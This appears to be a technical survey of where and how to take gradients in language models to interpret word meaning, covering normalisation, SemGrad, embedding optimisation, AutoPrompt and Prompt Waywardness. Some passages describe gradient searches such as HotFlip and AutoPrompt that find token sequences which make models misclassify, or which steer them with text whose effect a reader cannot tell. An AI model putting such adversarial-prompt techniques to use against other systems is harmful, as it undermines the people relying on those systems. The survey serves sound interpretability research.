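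Attention spreads a change at one position to later ones. In an early layer, the gradient at "Messi" therefore adds up the effects that reach the prediction through "Messi", "plays" and "for". By a late layer, attention may already have copied the relevant information from "Messi" to "for", and the gradient at "Messi" covers only what attention has yet to copy. After the last attention stage, the gradient of the next-token prediction is exactly zero at every position except the last, so a zero gradient at "Messi" there does not show that the name is irrelevant to the prediction.

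For the same reason, the direction found for a concept at one layer may differ from the one found at another, and the Jacobian lens gives readable tokens at only some layers.

### One embedding of "bank", two gradients

A toy model receives two prompts that end in "bank", one about a river bank and one about a savings bank. The input embedding of "bank" is (1, 1), where the first coordinate represents rivers and the second represents money. The lower layers double whichever coordinate the context supports. The upper layers then subtract the second coordinate from the first to get the output, which is the logit of "erosion" minus the logit of "account".

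| | River prompt | Money prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Input embedding | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Activation at mid-depth | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Output | 1 | −1 |
| Gradient at mid-depth | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Gradient at the input embedding | (2, −1) | (1, −2) |

The input embedding is the same in both prompts, but the gradients there differ because the Jacobian of the lower layers doubles the first coordinate in the river prompt and the second in the money prompt. At mid-depth, the activations differ, but the gradients are the same because they depend only on the upper layers, which apply the same rule to both prompts in this model. In a real transformer the upper layers are nonlinear too, so the mid-depth gradients would usually differ as well.

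A researcher who wants to know which sense the model assigns to "bank" should therefore look at the mid-depth activation, because the embedding can't show it. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) models the vector for "bank" as roughly an average of vectors for its separate senses, weighted by how often each occurs. On that account, a step away from the embedding of "bank" starts from a blend of senses that doesn't match the word's meaning in any particular sentence.

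Real models show the same pattern in their activations. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) traced "bank" through GPT-2 Small, an early language model, in a paragraph that uses the word twice for the financial institution and twice for a riverbank. They used independent component analysis, a statistical method that finds directions, called components, along which activations have an unusually lopsided or spiky distribution. People then labelled each component by reading the texts that scored highest on it. At the input embedding, all four occurrences had the same components, with labels such as "Bank, Mortgage", "A Room or Place" and "Letter B". By layer 10, the first financial "bank" scored highly on components for departments and investment, while the first river "bank", which follows "sitting on the grassy", scored highly on components for crouching and body movement.

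The fourth "bank" is a river bank, but its activations still included financial components. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, and the words that identify it as a river bank ("of earth holding the river in place") come later. The preceding words mention counters, accounts and vaults, so the financial reading is reasonable at that point.

The gradient at that position can also depend on later words, up to the chosen output. If that output is the prediction after "of earth holding the", the backward pass goes through those words before it reaches "bank", so they can affect the gradient there. The activation at "bank" depends only on the text up to that point, so even at the same layer and position, the activation and the gradient may reflect different evidence about what the word means.

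*Let's Play Mono-Poly* (2021) measures how much a word's activations vary with context by taking the average cosine between them in ten different sentences. The average is lower at layers where context has more influence. But a shift towards the right sense is modest evidence of meaning. *Word meaning in minds and machines* (2020) finds such shifts for "bank" in both GPT-2 and BERT, a model that uses the context on both sides of a word, and cautions that they don't show that the model represents the correct sense in any detail.

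### Where exactly the bottom of the network is

"The gradient at the input embedding" can refer to several vectors. Between the embedding table and the first attention stage, a model may do some or all of the following, and a researcher can take the gradient before or after each one.

- Look up the token. A gradient with respect to the table's row for "bank" adds up the gradients at every occurrence of the word, so in Liu and Han's paragraph it would merge the river uses with the financial ones. Some models, GPT-2 among them, also use this table as the unembedding matrix, and then the row's gradient includes the word's role as a possible output. A gradient at one position includes neither.
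- Scale the embedding. Google's Gemma models multiply each input embedding by the square root of the number of dimensions, which is 48 for a model with 2,304 dimensions. The gradient before scaling then points in the same direction as the gradient after it but is 48 times as long. An experiment that takes steps of fixed size along the gradient will behave very differently at the two places.
- Add a position vector. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position. Addition leaves the gradient alone but changes the vector that goes with it. If the gradient is (3, −1), the embedding (1, 0) and the position vector (0, 2), the dot product of gradient and vector is 3 before the addition and 1 after it. Llama and Qwen models encode position inside the attention stage instead, so the question doesn't arise for them.
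- Normalise the result. BERT normalises the sum of its embeddings before anything else reads it. In GPT-2 and Llama, the first normalisation feeds only the attention stage, and the residual stream carries the original vector past it.

Papers differ in where they take the gradient. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) uses the embeddings after the position vectors have been added, which is reasonable for measuring how much each position matters. To look up the nearest token, however, a researcher would first have to subtract the position vector, because the embedding table contains no position vectors.

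Comparing gradients at the last layer with those at earlier layers can also be misleading. Liu and Han point out that Hugging Face's widely used software returns GPT-2's last activation after the final normalisation, while its other activations come straight from the residual stream. Someone who compares gradients across layers will therefore find a jump at the last one, partly caused by the software.

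### Why a gradient can be perpendicular to its own activation

Normalisation needs more care than the other steps because it changes the gradient's direction. Suppose that a normalisation step directly follows a vector h, and that the output f depends on h only through that step. Normalisation divides out the length, so for any positive number c

f(ch) = f(h)

The right side doesn't depend on c, so the rate of change of the left side with respect to c must be zero. By the chain rule, at c = 1 that rate is the dot product of h with the gradient of f at h. Therefore

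h · gradient = 0

and the gradient is perpendicular to the vector.

Take h = (3, 4), RMSNorm with gains of 1, and a token whose unembedding row is (1, 0). The mean of the squares is (9 + 16)/2 = 12.5, and its square root is about 3.54. Dividing h by this gives (0.85, 1.13), so the token's logit is about 0.85. As a function of h, the logit is √2 × h₁/‖h‖, where h₁ is the first coordinate and ‖h‖ is the length of h. Its gradient at (3, 4) is

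√2 × (1/5 − 9/125, −12/125) = √2 × (0.128, −0.096)

Multiplying each coordinate of the gradient by the matching coordinate of h gives √2 × 0.384 and √2 × (−0.384), which add up to 0.

Many researchers use this product, gradient times input, as a word-importance score. Here the score is 0, even though the logit is 0.85 and the activation h is its only input. The score is 0 because summing gradient times input measures the effect of making h longer or shorter, which here doesn't change the logit.

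Normalisation also makes the gradient of a token's logit with respect to the final activation differ from the token's unembedding row. The gradient is the row minus its component along the activation, rescaled. In the example, the row is (1, 0) and the gradient points along (0.8, −0.6), so their cosine is 0.8. The more closely the activation lines up with the row, the further the gradient's direction is from the row's. The correction would hardly matter if the activation and row had a cosine of 0.1, because the gradient and row would then have a cosine of 0.995.

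The gradient's length changes too. Doubling h to (6, 8) leaves the logit at 0.85 but halves the gradient. *Observable Propagation* (2023) derives the same rule for LayerNorm, where the gradient's length is approximately inversely proportional to the input's. So if the activations at one layer are ten times as long as at another, their gradients may be shorter for that reason alone. LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, so adding the same number to every coordinate of h doesn't change the logit either. The gradient's coordinates therefore add up to 0.

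Real normalisation steps add a tiny constant ε to the variance or mean square to avoid dividing by zero, so the cancellation isn't perfect. Ali and colleagues prove that, for LayerNorm, the total of gradient times input below the step equals the total above it multiplied by

1 − Var/(ε + Var)

where Var is the variance of the coordinates. With ε = 0.00001 and a variance of 1, only one part in 100,000 survives. With a variance of 0.0001, which is possible for input embeddings with very small entries, about 9 percent does.

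The result applies only to some vectors. One is the activation just before the final normalisation, at the position whose next token the model is predicting. Another is BERT's summed embeddings, although the gradient there is perpendicular to the sum and not necessarily to the word's own embedding. In a model such as Llama, the result also applies to the activation that enters the last layer at any earlier position, because that activation can affect the prediction only through the layer's attention stage, which normalises it before using it.

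Rescaling a vector in the middle of the residual stream generally affects later layers, because each layer adds its output to the unnormalised vector. If the next layer adds (1, 0) in both cases, then (3, 4) becomes (4, 4), while the doubled vector (6, 8) becomes (7, 8). These point in different directions, so they remain different after normalisation.

Ali and colleagues propose fixing this by treating the attention weights and the number that normalisation divides by as constants when computing the gradient. In the worked example, the gradient becomes about (0.28, 0), and gradient times input gives 0.85, exactly the logit. The detached Jacobian described earlier uses the same method, which *Equivalent linear mappings of large language models* applies layer by layer to Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama models.

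However, the repaired gradient no longer predicts the effect of a small change to the vector. If h₂ rises from 4 to 4.1, the logit falls by about 0.013. The true gradient predicts a fall of 0.014, and the repaired gradient predicts no change. The repaired gradient is useful for dividing a logit among its inputs, but the true gradient is better for predicting what the model would do if the vector changed. The argument for reading meaning from gradients depends on the effects of small changes, so it supports only the true gradient.

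### Which token stands for the concept

Concepts and tokens don't match one to one. A model may split "riverbank" into "river" and "bank", and then the gradient consists of two vectors at two positions. Adding up their effects can give the wrong total when the output depends on both pieces occurring together. Suppose the output is u × v, where u is 1 if "river" is present and 0 if it is absent, and v is the same for "bank". With both pieces present, the slope is 1 for each, so the predicted drop from removing the whole word is 2, but the actual drop is 1. The only sure way to measure the effect of the whole word is to replace both pieces and run the model again.

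A word can also correspond to several tokens, since most vocabularies have separate entries for "bank", "Bank" and "bank" with a leading space, each with its own embedding and logit. The variants differ in spelling, in where they can occur, and in what the model has learned about each. Liu and Han found a "Letter B" component in the embedding of "bank" and a "Letter Q" component in a Qwen model's embedding of "queen", so a readout that returns words beginning with B may reflect spelling.

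When the variants are possible outputs, a researcher can add their probabilities and differentiate the logarithm of the total. The result is an average of the variants' log-probability gradients, weighted by each variant's share of the total. If "bank" with a leading space has a probability of 0.3 and "Bank" has 0.1, their weights are three quarters and one quarter. The researcher doesn't have to guess which form matters, but a variant with almost no probability in this context has almost no influence on the combined gradient.

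The token position matters as well. In a left-to-right model, the activation at "river" in "river bank" can't contain the information that "bank" comes next, so the activation at "bank" is the earliest that could represent the whole phrase. The model may use that information at a later position, such as the full stop or the first token of its reply. One has to find the best position by experiment, because the mathematics doesn't determine it.

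### Which output to differentiate

The gradients of a single logit, a difference between two logits and a loss can also point in different directions. Suppose the final activation after normalisation is (1, 0) and the vocabulary has three tokens: "account" with unembedding row (2, 0), "erosion" with (0, 2) and "of" with (0, 0). The logits are 2, 0 and 0, and the probabilities are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11.

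| Output | Gradient at the final activation |
|---|---|
| Logit of "account" | (2, 0) |
| Logit of "account" minus logit of "erosion" | (2, −2) |
| Logit of "account" minus logit of "of" | (2, 0) |
| Loss with "account" as the target | (−0.43, 0.21) |

The difference between "account" and "erosion" reflects the contrast between money and rivers, but the difference between "account" and "of" doesn't, because "of" is related to neither. The loss compares "account" with every token at once, with the sign reversed. A claim that a gradient reveals the financial sense of "bank" may therefore depend on which token the researcher compared with "account", and trying several would show whether it does.

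### SemGrad: choosing the place by how well it preserves meaning

*Gradients with Respect to Semantics Preserving Embeddings* (2026) chooses the layer and position by measurement. Its method, SemGrad, estimates how uncertain a model is about its answer. The reasoning is that if the model is confident, a slight change to the question that keeps its meaning shouldn't change the probability of the answer much. So the gradient of that probability should be small if it is taken at a vector that captures the question's meaning.

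To find such vectors, the paper generates five paraphrases of each question with a DeepSeek model and runs the questions and paraphrases through the model under study. For each layer and each of the last ten input positions, it computes a Semantic Preservation Score, which is the average cosine between activations for paraphrases of the same question minus the average cosine between activations for different questions. If paraphrases have an average cosine of 0.9 and unrelated questions 0.6, the score is 0.3. A high score means that rewording a question changes the activation much less than asking a different question does.

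In each of the three models, the same position scored best on average across all the datasets. For Mistral-Nemo 12B it was the last token of the question. For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B it was a formatting marker that the chat template inserts. Scores at the best position were near zero in the lower half of the layers and high across a band in the upper half.

The paper attributes the low scores to early layers encoding words more than meanings. A simpler explanation for the formatting markers is that a marker has the same input embedding whatever the question, so paraphrases and unrelated questions look equally similar at that position until attention brings in information about the question. The low score shows that the question's meaning hasn't reached that position yet, but it may already be present at others.

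SemGrad computes the gradient of the whole answer's log-probability with respect to the activations at the chosen position in every layer of the upper half except the last. It leaves out the last layer because that layer mainly serves to predict the next token. It weights each answer token by the entropy of the model's prediction at that point (how spread out the probabilities are), so predictable words count for little. The score is the average absolute value of the gradient's coordinates, and a higher score means more uncertainty.

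The paper compared SemGrad with eleven existing methods on SciQ, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. SciQ and TriviaQA contain factual questions with a single right answer, while many TruthfulQA questions have several acceptable answers. The results below are given as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, scaled so that guessing gives 50 and a perfect method gives 100. SAR, the best of the existing methods, samples several answers to each question. ParaGrad, the paper's own alternative, uses the gradient with respect to the unembedding matrix, and HybridGrad combines it with SemGrad.

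| Questions | SAR | ParaGrad | SemGrad | HybridGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 74.9 | 75.0 | 74.5 | 75.3 |
| TriviaQA | 84.1 | 84.8 | 82.5 | 83.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 67.0 | 67.0 | 70.3 | 70.5 |
| Average | 75.3 | 75.6 | 75.8 | 76.6 |

SemGrad scores only about 0.2 points higher than ParaGrad overall. It does about three points better on TruthfulQA but worse on the other two datasets. On Llama, SemGrad added about 0.2 seconds per TruthfulQA question, compared with 0.55 seconds for SAR.

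Another of the paper's experiments kept the output the same and varied only where it took the gradient, across the layers and the last five input positions of Llama and Qwen. Places with a higher Semantic Preservation Score gave better estimates of uncertainty, and the difference must come from the choice of place. An earlier paper, *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024), uses gradients for a different purpose. Its method computes the gradient of a loss at the embedding of each token in an answer, to help decide which token to replace to get an answer with a different meaning.

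This is good evidence that gradients at some places are more useful than at others, but weaker evidence that they measure sensitivity to meaning. A gradient's size reflects sensitivity to activation changes in every direction, including many that no paraphrase would cause. A more direct test would take the dot product of the gradient with the difference between the activations for a question and its paraphrase.

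The model's confidence also shrinks the gradient, regardless of paraphrasing, because the gradient of a token's log-probability approaches zero as the model becomes certain of that token. The entropy weight does too. The paper describes SemGrad as independent of how sharply the model's predictions are peaked, which is hard to reconcile with this saturation. SemGrad also reduces each gradient to one number, which discards the direction that someone asking what a concept means would want to know.

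### How to check each choice

None of these choices has a single right answer, but each has a test that would show whether a finding depends on it.

| Choice | What it changes | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Multiplies the gradient by the Jacobian of the layers in between | Repeat at several layers, and at each one make a small change and rerun the model |
| Table row or single position | Merges all uses of a token, or keeps one | Compare the gradients at separate occurrences |
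| Before or after embedding scaling | The gradient's length, but not its direction | Confirm that gradient times input is the same on both sides |
| Before or after position vectors | The vector, but not its gradient | Subtract the position vector before looking up the nearest token |
| Before or after normalisation | The gradient's direction and length | Take the dot product of gradient and vector; a value near 0 may only reflect normalisation |
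| Pieces of a split word | Whether the estimate captures their joint effect | Replace all the pieces together and rerun the model |
| Spelling variant | Which of several embeddings or logits stands for the word | Repeat with the other variants, or add their probabilities |
| Position | How much of the text the activation can reflect | Compare paraphrases with unrelated texts at each position |
| Output | The gradient's direction and sign | Try several rival tokens, and compare with the loss |

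## Experiments that follow or decode gradients at the input embeddings

The input embeddings are a natural place to start because each vector in the embedding table corresponds to a known token. If a gradient points from one token's embedding towards another's, a researcher can look up the second token. The example of "bark" and "neigh" comes from an informal attempt at this that Kyle Pena described in *Gradient Descent on Token Input Embeddings* in 2025.

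### From "bark" towards "neigh"

Pena used ModernBERT-large, a small model that fills in blanks using the words on both sides. He gave it two prompts, "The animal that says bark is a ____" and "The animal that says neigh is a ____", and recorded the probabilities it assigned to possible words for each blank. The probabilities for the second prompt, which favored "horse", became the target for the first. He then computed the gradient of the cross-entropy at each token's input embedding. Cross-entropy is the usual loss extended to a target that spreads its probability over several tokens. The gradient shows how changes to the embeddings of the "bark" prompt would move the answer toward or away from "horse".

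The three longest gradients were at "says", "dog" and "animal", which he found encouraging. The prompt doesn't contain "dog", so "dog" must be a mistake, perhaps for "bark".

He next looked for the token whose embedding had the highest cosine with the gradient, hoping for something like "neigh", but didn't find one. He then compared the gradient with the displacement from "bark" to each token, which is more sensible, and got the same tokens. He attributed this to the gradients being nearly perpendicular to the original embeddings, with cosines of about −0.01.

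Some of this agreement was inevitable. If g is the gradient, b the embedding of "bark" and v the embedding of some other token, then

g · (v − b) = g · v − g · b

The last term is the same for every v, so subtracting b never changes a ranking by dot product. It can change a ranking by cosine, because the cosine also divides by the distance from b to v. But that ranking will hardly change if g · b is close to zero and most tokens are about equally far from "bark".

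Pena's lookup may also have the wrong sign. The negative of the loss gradient points towards "horse", but his formula uses the gradient itself. Unless his code flips the sign somewhere else, the readout listed tokens to move away from.

A gradient describes only the first small step, so Pena next took many steps. He updated the input embeddings with Adam, a standard training algorithm that follows the gradient while adjusting the step size for each coordinate, and kept the model's weights fixed. The predictions soon matched the target, but after 500 steps the embedding of "bark" had moved only 0.8, while the distance between "bark" and "neigh" is about 2.5. The nearest token to the moved embedding was still "bark", by both cosine and straight-line distance, and this remained true after 10,000 steps.

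The embedding's displacement pointed more closely towards "neigh" than towards any other token in the vocabulary, with a cosine of about 0.3. The embedding moved 0.8 units, which at that angle took it 0.24 units towards "neigh", or about a tenth of the original distance of 2.5. Most of the movement was at right angles to that direction, and the embedding was still about 2.4 units from "neigh" at the end.

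The embedding of "bark" could stay near its starting point because Adam could also change the embeddings of the other words. Adam was adjusting about 7,000 numbers, 1,024 for each of seven words, so small changes to "says" and "animal" could provide part of the reduction in loss.

When he repeated the exercise on 64 examples, the distances again levelled off while the predictions converged on their targets. He describes "bark" as a contrived example and something of an outlier, so the move towards "neigh" is a single favorable case. He also found that the movement was spread evenly across tokens and coordinates. Adam tends to produce this evenness by itself, since it enlarges steps for coordinates with small gradients and shrinks them for coordinates with large ones.

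### Solutions close to everywhere

Pena conjectures that the problem is overparameterised, with many more adjustable numbers than it needs. In his view, there are almost no local minima where the search could get stuck, and the settings that give the desired prediction form a vast connected surface passing close to every starting point. Very few points on that surface would correspond to sensible words, so there would be no reason to expect the search to end at one.

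As a control, he replaced the embeddings with random points drawn from an ellipsoid fitted to the embedding table, which made the prompt meaningless. The search still converged every time, and no token moved far enough to change its nearest neighbor. This is the most informative result in the study. If a meaningless prompt can produce the same prediction after equally small changes to its embeddings, then changing the prediction from "dog" to "horse" does not show that the embedding of "bark" has come to mean "neigh".

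The control supports the claim that there is a solution close to every point, but it doesn't test whether the solutions form one connected surface or whether local minima are rare. It also leaves open the question raised by the cosine of 0.3. Answering it would require checking whether the random prompts also moved towards "neigh". If they did, the direction would reflect the target rather than anything about "bark".

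He then repeated the control on Llama-3.2-1B, with 64 random prompts of different lengths and the probabilities for the "neigh" prompt as the target. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target fell below 0.01 in under 1,000 steps. The embeddings again moved a short way compared with the distances between random pairs of tokens, and nearly every coordinate changed by less than 0.02. This time the nearest tokens changed, from one piece of nonsense to another. He doesn't know why, but a random point may be almost equally far from many tokens, in which case a slight move could change which is nearest.

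### Why the gradients were perpendicular to the embeddings

The cosine of −0.01 needs no theory about loss surfaces. It has two plainer explanations, and neither involves the meaning of "bark".

The first is the normalisation result from the previous section: if the model uses a vector only after normalising it, the gradient at that vector is perpendicular to it. ModernBERT meets this condition at its input embeddings. According to *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the model, ModernBERT has a LayerNorm directly after the embedding table and omits the one that would otherwise open the first attention stage. It also encodes position inside the attention stages, so it adds no position vector to the embedding. The gradient at every input embedding should therefore be almost exactly perpendicular to that embedding, whatever the prompt or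 target.

The second explanation is that random vectors in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. If we rotate the space so that the first of two random vectors of length 1 lies along the first axis, their cosine is the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's coordinates add up to 1, so with 1,024 coordinates each square averages 1/1,024, and the typical size of the cosine is 1/32, or about 0.03. A value of −0.01 is well within that range.

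Scale invariance fits the reported numbers better than chance does. Chance would scatter the cosines on both sides of zero with a spread of about 0.03, but Pena reports that all of them were about −0.01. Exact invariance would give zero, and the constant ε in the normalisation step should shift the cosines by less than 0.01 for embeddings of this size, so rounding or some detail of the code may explain the remaining difference. Measuring the cosines in Llama-3.2-1B would easily separate the two explanations, because the residual stream there bypasses the first normalisation step and only the argument from dimensions applies.

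Normalisation also makes gradients longer at shorter embeddings, so "says" may have come first partly because its embedding is short.

The cosine of 0.3, however, is about ten times the typical value for random vectors. Warner and colleagues give the vocabulary as 50,368 entries, and the best match among that many random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.13. The comparison is rough because embeddings are not random directions, but it suggests that the move towards "neigh" was not an accident. In this example, following the gradient for hundreds of steps revealed something that a lookup on the first gradient had missed.

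### Swapping whole tokens

Researchers had been using gradients at the input embeddings for years before this, mostly without asking what direction they point in. *HotFlip*, a method from 2017, uses them to estimate what would happen if one token replaced another:

estimated change in output = g · (new embedding − old embedding)

*HotFlip* (2017) applied the estimate to a classifier that reads text letter by letter, to find the single change most likely to make it misclassify the text. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, notes that without the estimate, every possible swap needs its own forward pass. With ModernBERT's vocabulary, a seven-token prompt would need more than 350,000 forward passes instead of one backward pass.

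Unlike a cosine readout, this estimate doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, and it accounts for the distance to the new token. But it is less reliable when that distance is large.

In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) built a search on this estimate that allowed for its unreliability. They wanted to know what BERT and RoBERTa, a model of the same type, had learned about tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. They added a few extra tokens and a blank to every review, and took the word the model put in the blank as its answer. To choose the extra tokens, they ranked the whole vocabulary by the dot product of each token's embedding with the gradient, ran the model on the top 10 or 100 candidates for a position, and kept the one that worked best. They then repeated the process.

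The prompts worked well. On a standard set of film reviews, RoBERTa reached 91.4% accuracy, compared with 85.2% for a prompt written by hand, and BERT reached 82.3%, compared with 63.2%. On a test of factual knowledge, the first answer was right 43.3% of the time, compared with 34.1% for the best earlier single prompt. But the best extra text for RoBERTa was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", and a reader couldn't work out the task from that.

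Shin and colleagues ran the model on real tokens, so their result is causal evidence, which Pena's lookup does not provide. It shows that the gradient is useful for shortlisting tokens, and that tokens can have the desired effect on a model even when a person reading them could not tell what that effect is.

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) had earlier met a similar problem in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, while looking for the inputs that most activate a single neuron. They used Imaginet, a recurrent network in which one half predicts the next word of an image caption and the other half predicts features of the image. When they let the gradient move the embeddings freely, the resulting embeddings had an average cosine similarity of only 0.24 with the nearest real word, and those nearest words did not activate the neurons very strongly.

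They did better by using a technique called the Gumbel softmax to optimise a probability for each word in the vocabulary and gradually force nearly all the probability onto one word. On average, the five-word inputs found this way activated the neurons more than any phrase in the captions did. For one neuron, the caption phrase with the highest activation was "pizza a sandwich and appetizers", at 48, while the optimised input "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas" reached 64.

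The most useful case was the neuron in the language half that predicts the word "race". The caption phrase that activated it most strongly was about a horse race, but the optimised input included both "horseback" and "motocycles" (the misspelling is in the model's vocabulary). Searching the captions had missed the neuron's response to motorcycles, perhaps because captions rarely mention both. However, Poerner and colleagues assume that an input that activates a neuron more strongly represents it better, and the "fangs" example is a reason to doubt this.

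### Vectors that work and nearest tokens that mislead

In all these experiments, people looked at the tokens near an optimised vector, hoping they would describe what the vector does. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, tested this by trying to produce vectors whose nearby tokens don't describe what the vectors do.

The experiment used prompt tuning, which puts a row of adjustable vectors in front of the text and trains them while the model stays frozen. It covered five classification tasks on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters). For each task, the researchers picked 62 irrelevant texts: 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences from a large collection of text. During training, they added a penalty for moving the vectors away from the embeddings of an irrelevant text. They then replaced each trained vector with its nearest token, measured by dot product,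 and compared the result with that text.

| Task | Accuracy without the penalty | Accuracy with the penalty | Overlap with the irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two classes | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, five classes | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of question | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

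A sequence of vectors can classify film reviews almost as well as the best sequence available, even though its nearest tokens spell out a line of computer code. An overlap of 94% usually means one word differs. The overlap was noticeably lower only on the question task, at 86%.

The effect was stronger in larger models. For the two-class reviews, the relative loss of accuracy fell from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The effect was weaker with short prompts, and with only four vectors the overlap fell below 60%. The average loss of accuracy was about 1.5% whether the vectors were kept close to a true description of the task or to unrelated text.

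Khashabi and colleagues explain this with geometry. Each token has a region of infinitely many vectors that are closer to it than to any other token, and a deep network can respond to those vectors in very different ways. This would also explain how Pena's prompts reached their target while staying near their original words.

They also conclude that gradients alone are not enough to reverse engineer a model. Using gradients to search for an input that makes a question-answering model output "Joe Biden" would probably produce text that is neither fluent nor a description of Biden. They infer this from the results above and don't test it separately. They say gradients are still useful under tight restrictions, such as when "blue" may change only into another color.

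The experiment shows what can happen rather than what usually does, because the penalty was designed to make the nearest tokens misleading. Even so, where the overlap was imperfect, some words hinted at the task. In a prompt for film reviews, "passive sheep" became "terrible sheep", and "terrible" also appeared in the middle of the computer code. A news prompt gained the word "Category". Another gained "Messi", so these few selected examples shouldn't be given much weight.

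This result does not show that gradients have no readable direction, because the nearest token only describes where a vector is. Whatever makes a wayward prompt solve its task must lie in the vector's small displacement from the embedding of the irrelevant text, which the lookup discards. Pena's trained "bark" was also still nearest to "bark", and only the displacement pointed to "neigh". Decoding the displacements of wayward prompts would be a fairer test of whether an optimised vector can be put into words.

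### Asking the model to define a new word

Researchers can also ask the model itself what a vector means. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B-IT, the chat version of Gemma-3-4B, and trained only that word's input embedding. They followed each of 700 questions with a request to give "a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap, and adjusted the embedding until the model gave a certain kind of answer, such as a flattering one. Then they asked the model what the word meant, although the training had included no definitions of it.

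A fluent definition could still be made up, so they checked it with what they call plug-in evaluation. They replaced the new word in the request with the definition and measured how much of the trained behavior returned. On their scale, 0% is the model's ordinary behavior and 100% is the behavior in the training examples.

| Behavior | Starting word | New word | Written description | Best synonym |
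|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | accurate | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | accurate | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | accurate | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | single | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | single | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | single | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | single | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The written descriptions did nearly as well as the trained word. In the model's description of the word that produced wrong answers, such responses show "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". That is a recognisable account of the behavior, and it came from a vector that started as a copy of the embedding of "single".

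However, a stronger model helped produce the descriptions. Hewitt and colleagues put twelve questions to Gemma, with and without the new word, and Gemini-2.5-Flash condensed the answers into one instruction. The instruction could therefore reflect Gemma's behavior in those answers as well as its statements about the word. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened with "like", since Gemma may have used "like" more often in its answers. The same could be true of flattery or brevity. A summary of Gemma's behavior would pass the plug-in test even if Gemma had no knowledge of the new word's meaning.

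Single-word synonyms avoid that problem, but they were less successful, and some looked odd to people. In an early trial, Gemma listed "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced one-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median response of Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had never been given the trained embedding, from 37 sentences to 4. The paper's term for such words is "machine-only synonyms". "Detailed", by contrast, seems a good synonym for a word that produces long answers, but asking for a detailed answer closed −6% of the gap, meaning the responses got slightly shorter.

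A simpler explanation for some of these synonyms may be that they partly describe the neighborhood where the embedding started, much as the nearest tokens did in the earlier experiments. For the word that produced frequent use of "like", Gemma gave "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". That embedding started at "single", and none of the four synonyms closed more than 5% of the gap. For the word that produced short answers, Gemma gave "exact", "precise" and "accurate", and the starting word was "accurate". The starting word can't explain every case, though, because "unproductive" and "nonfunctional" are much closer in meaning to refusing than to "single".

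The result for "accurate" also shows that the scale needs a control. Asking for an accurate answer closed 27% of the gap for short answers without any training. A synonym's score of 14% or 24% would be more convincing alongside scores for a few unrelated adjectives.

Even with these doubts, neologism learning gives better evidence than any nearest-token lookup that an input vector can have a meaning the model can express. Prompt Waywardness shows that the nearest tokens can be wrong about what a vector does, and neologism learning shows that the model's own description is often right, as judged by an intervention. But the model is describing a vector produced by training on thousands of examples. A single gradient at "bark" is only the first step of such training, and nobody in these studies asked a model to describe such a gradient.

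Training also sometimes made the new embeddings much longer than ordinary ones. This worried the authors, so they tried a version that penalises lengths far above 1. That version generally did somewhat better when they trained on several forms of the request.

### Exact reconstruction with the detached Jacobian

The experiments so far change the input embeddings. James Golden's detached Jacobian keeps them fixed and breaks one prediction down into contributions from each of them. This works because every operation in many current models can be written as A(x) × x, where the matrix A(x) depends on the input. Golden freezes the attention weights and the numbers that normalisation divides by, as Ali and colleagues do, and also freezes the nonlinear factor in each MLP's activation function.

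The result is one matrix for each input token. Multiplying each matrix by its token's embedding and adding up the results should give the model's final activation, and it does. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* reports a relative error of about one in a million at ordinary numerical precision, and *Equivalent linear mappings of large language models* reports less than one part in ten trillion at double precision. The same procedure with the ordinary Jacobian gives a sum far from the final activation.

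The detached Jacobian is not necessarily the more accurate of the two. An example is the function f = xy at x = 2 and y = 3, where the output is 6.

| | Gradient | Gradient times input | Predicted change if x rises by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze x | (0, 2) | 6 | 0 |
| Freeze y | (3, 0) | 6 | 0.3 |
| Freeze nothing | (3, 2) | 12 | 0.3 |

Both frozen versions reconstruct the output exactly, but each attributes all of it to a different input. The true gradient does not reconstruct the output, but it is the only one of the three that correctly predicts the effect of a small change in either input.

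Llama's MLPs contain a product of this kind. One factor goes through a nonlinear function called Swish, which multiplies a number by a value between 0 and 1, and the other factor is linear in the activation. Golden freezes the Swish factor. If he had instead frozen the linear factor and the multiplier inside Swish, he would have got different matrices and an equally exact reconstruction. So exactness shows that the arithmetic is right, but not that these particular matrices describe how the output depends on each word.

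Golden interprets the matrices with singular value decomposition, which splits each matrix into pairs of directions. Each pair has an input direction that the matrix responds to and an output direction that it produces in response, and a number gives the strength of the connection. Only a few pairs in each matrix are strong. He decodes the input directions by their cosine similarity to the input embeddings, and the output directions with the unembedding matrix.

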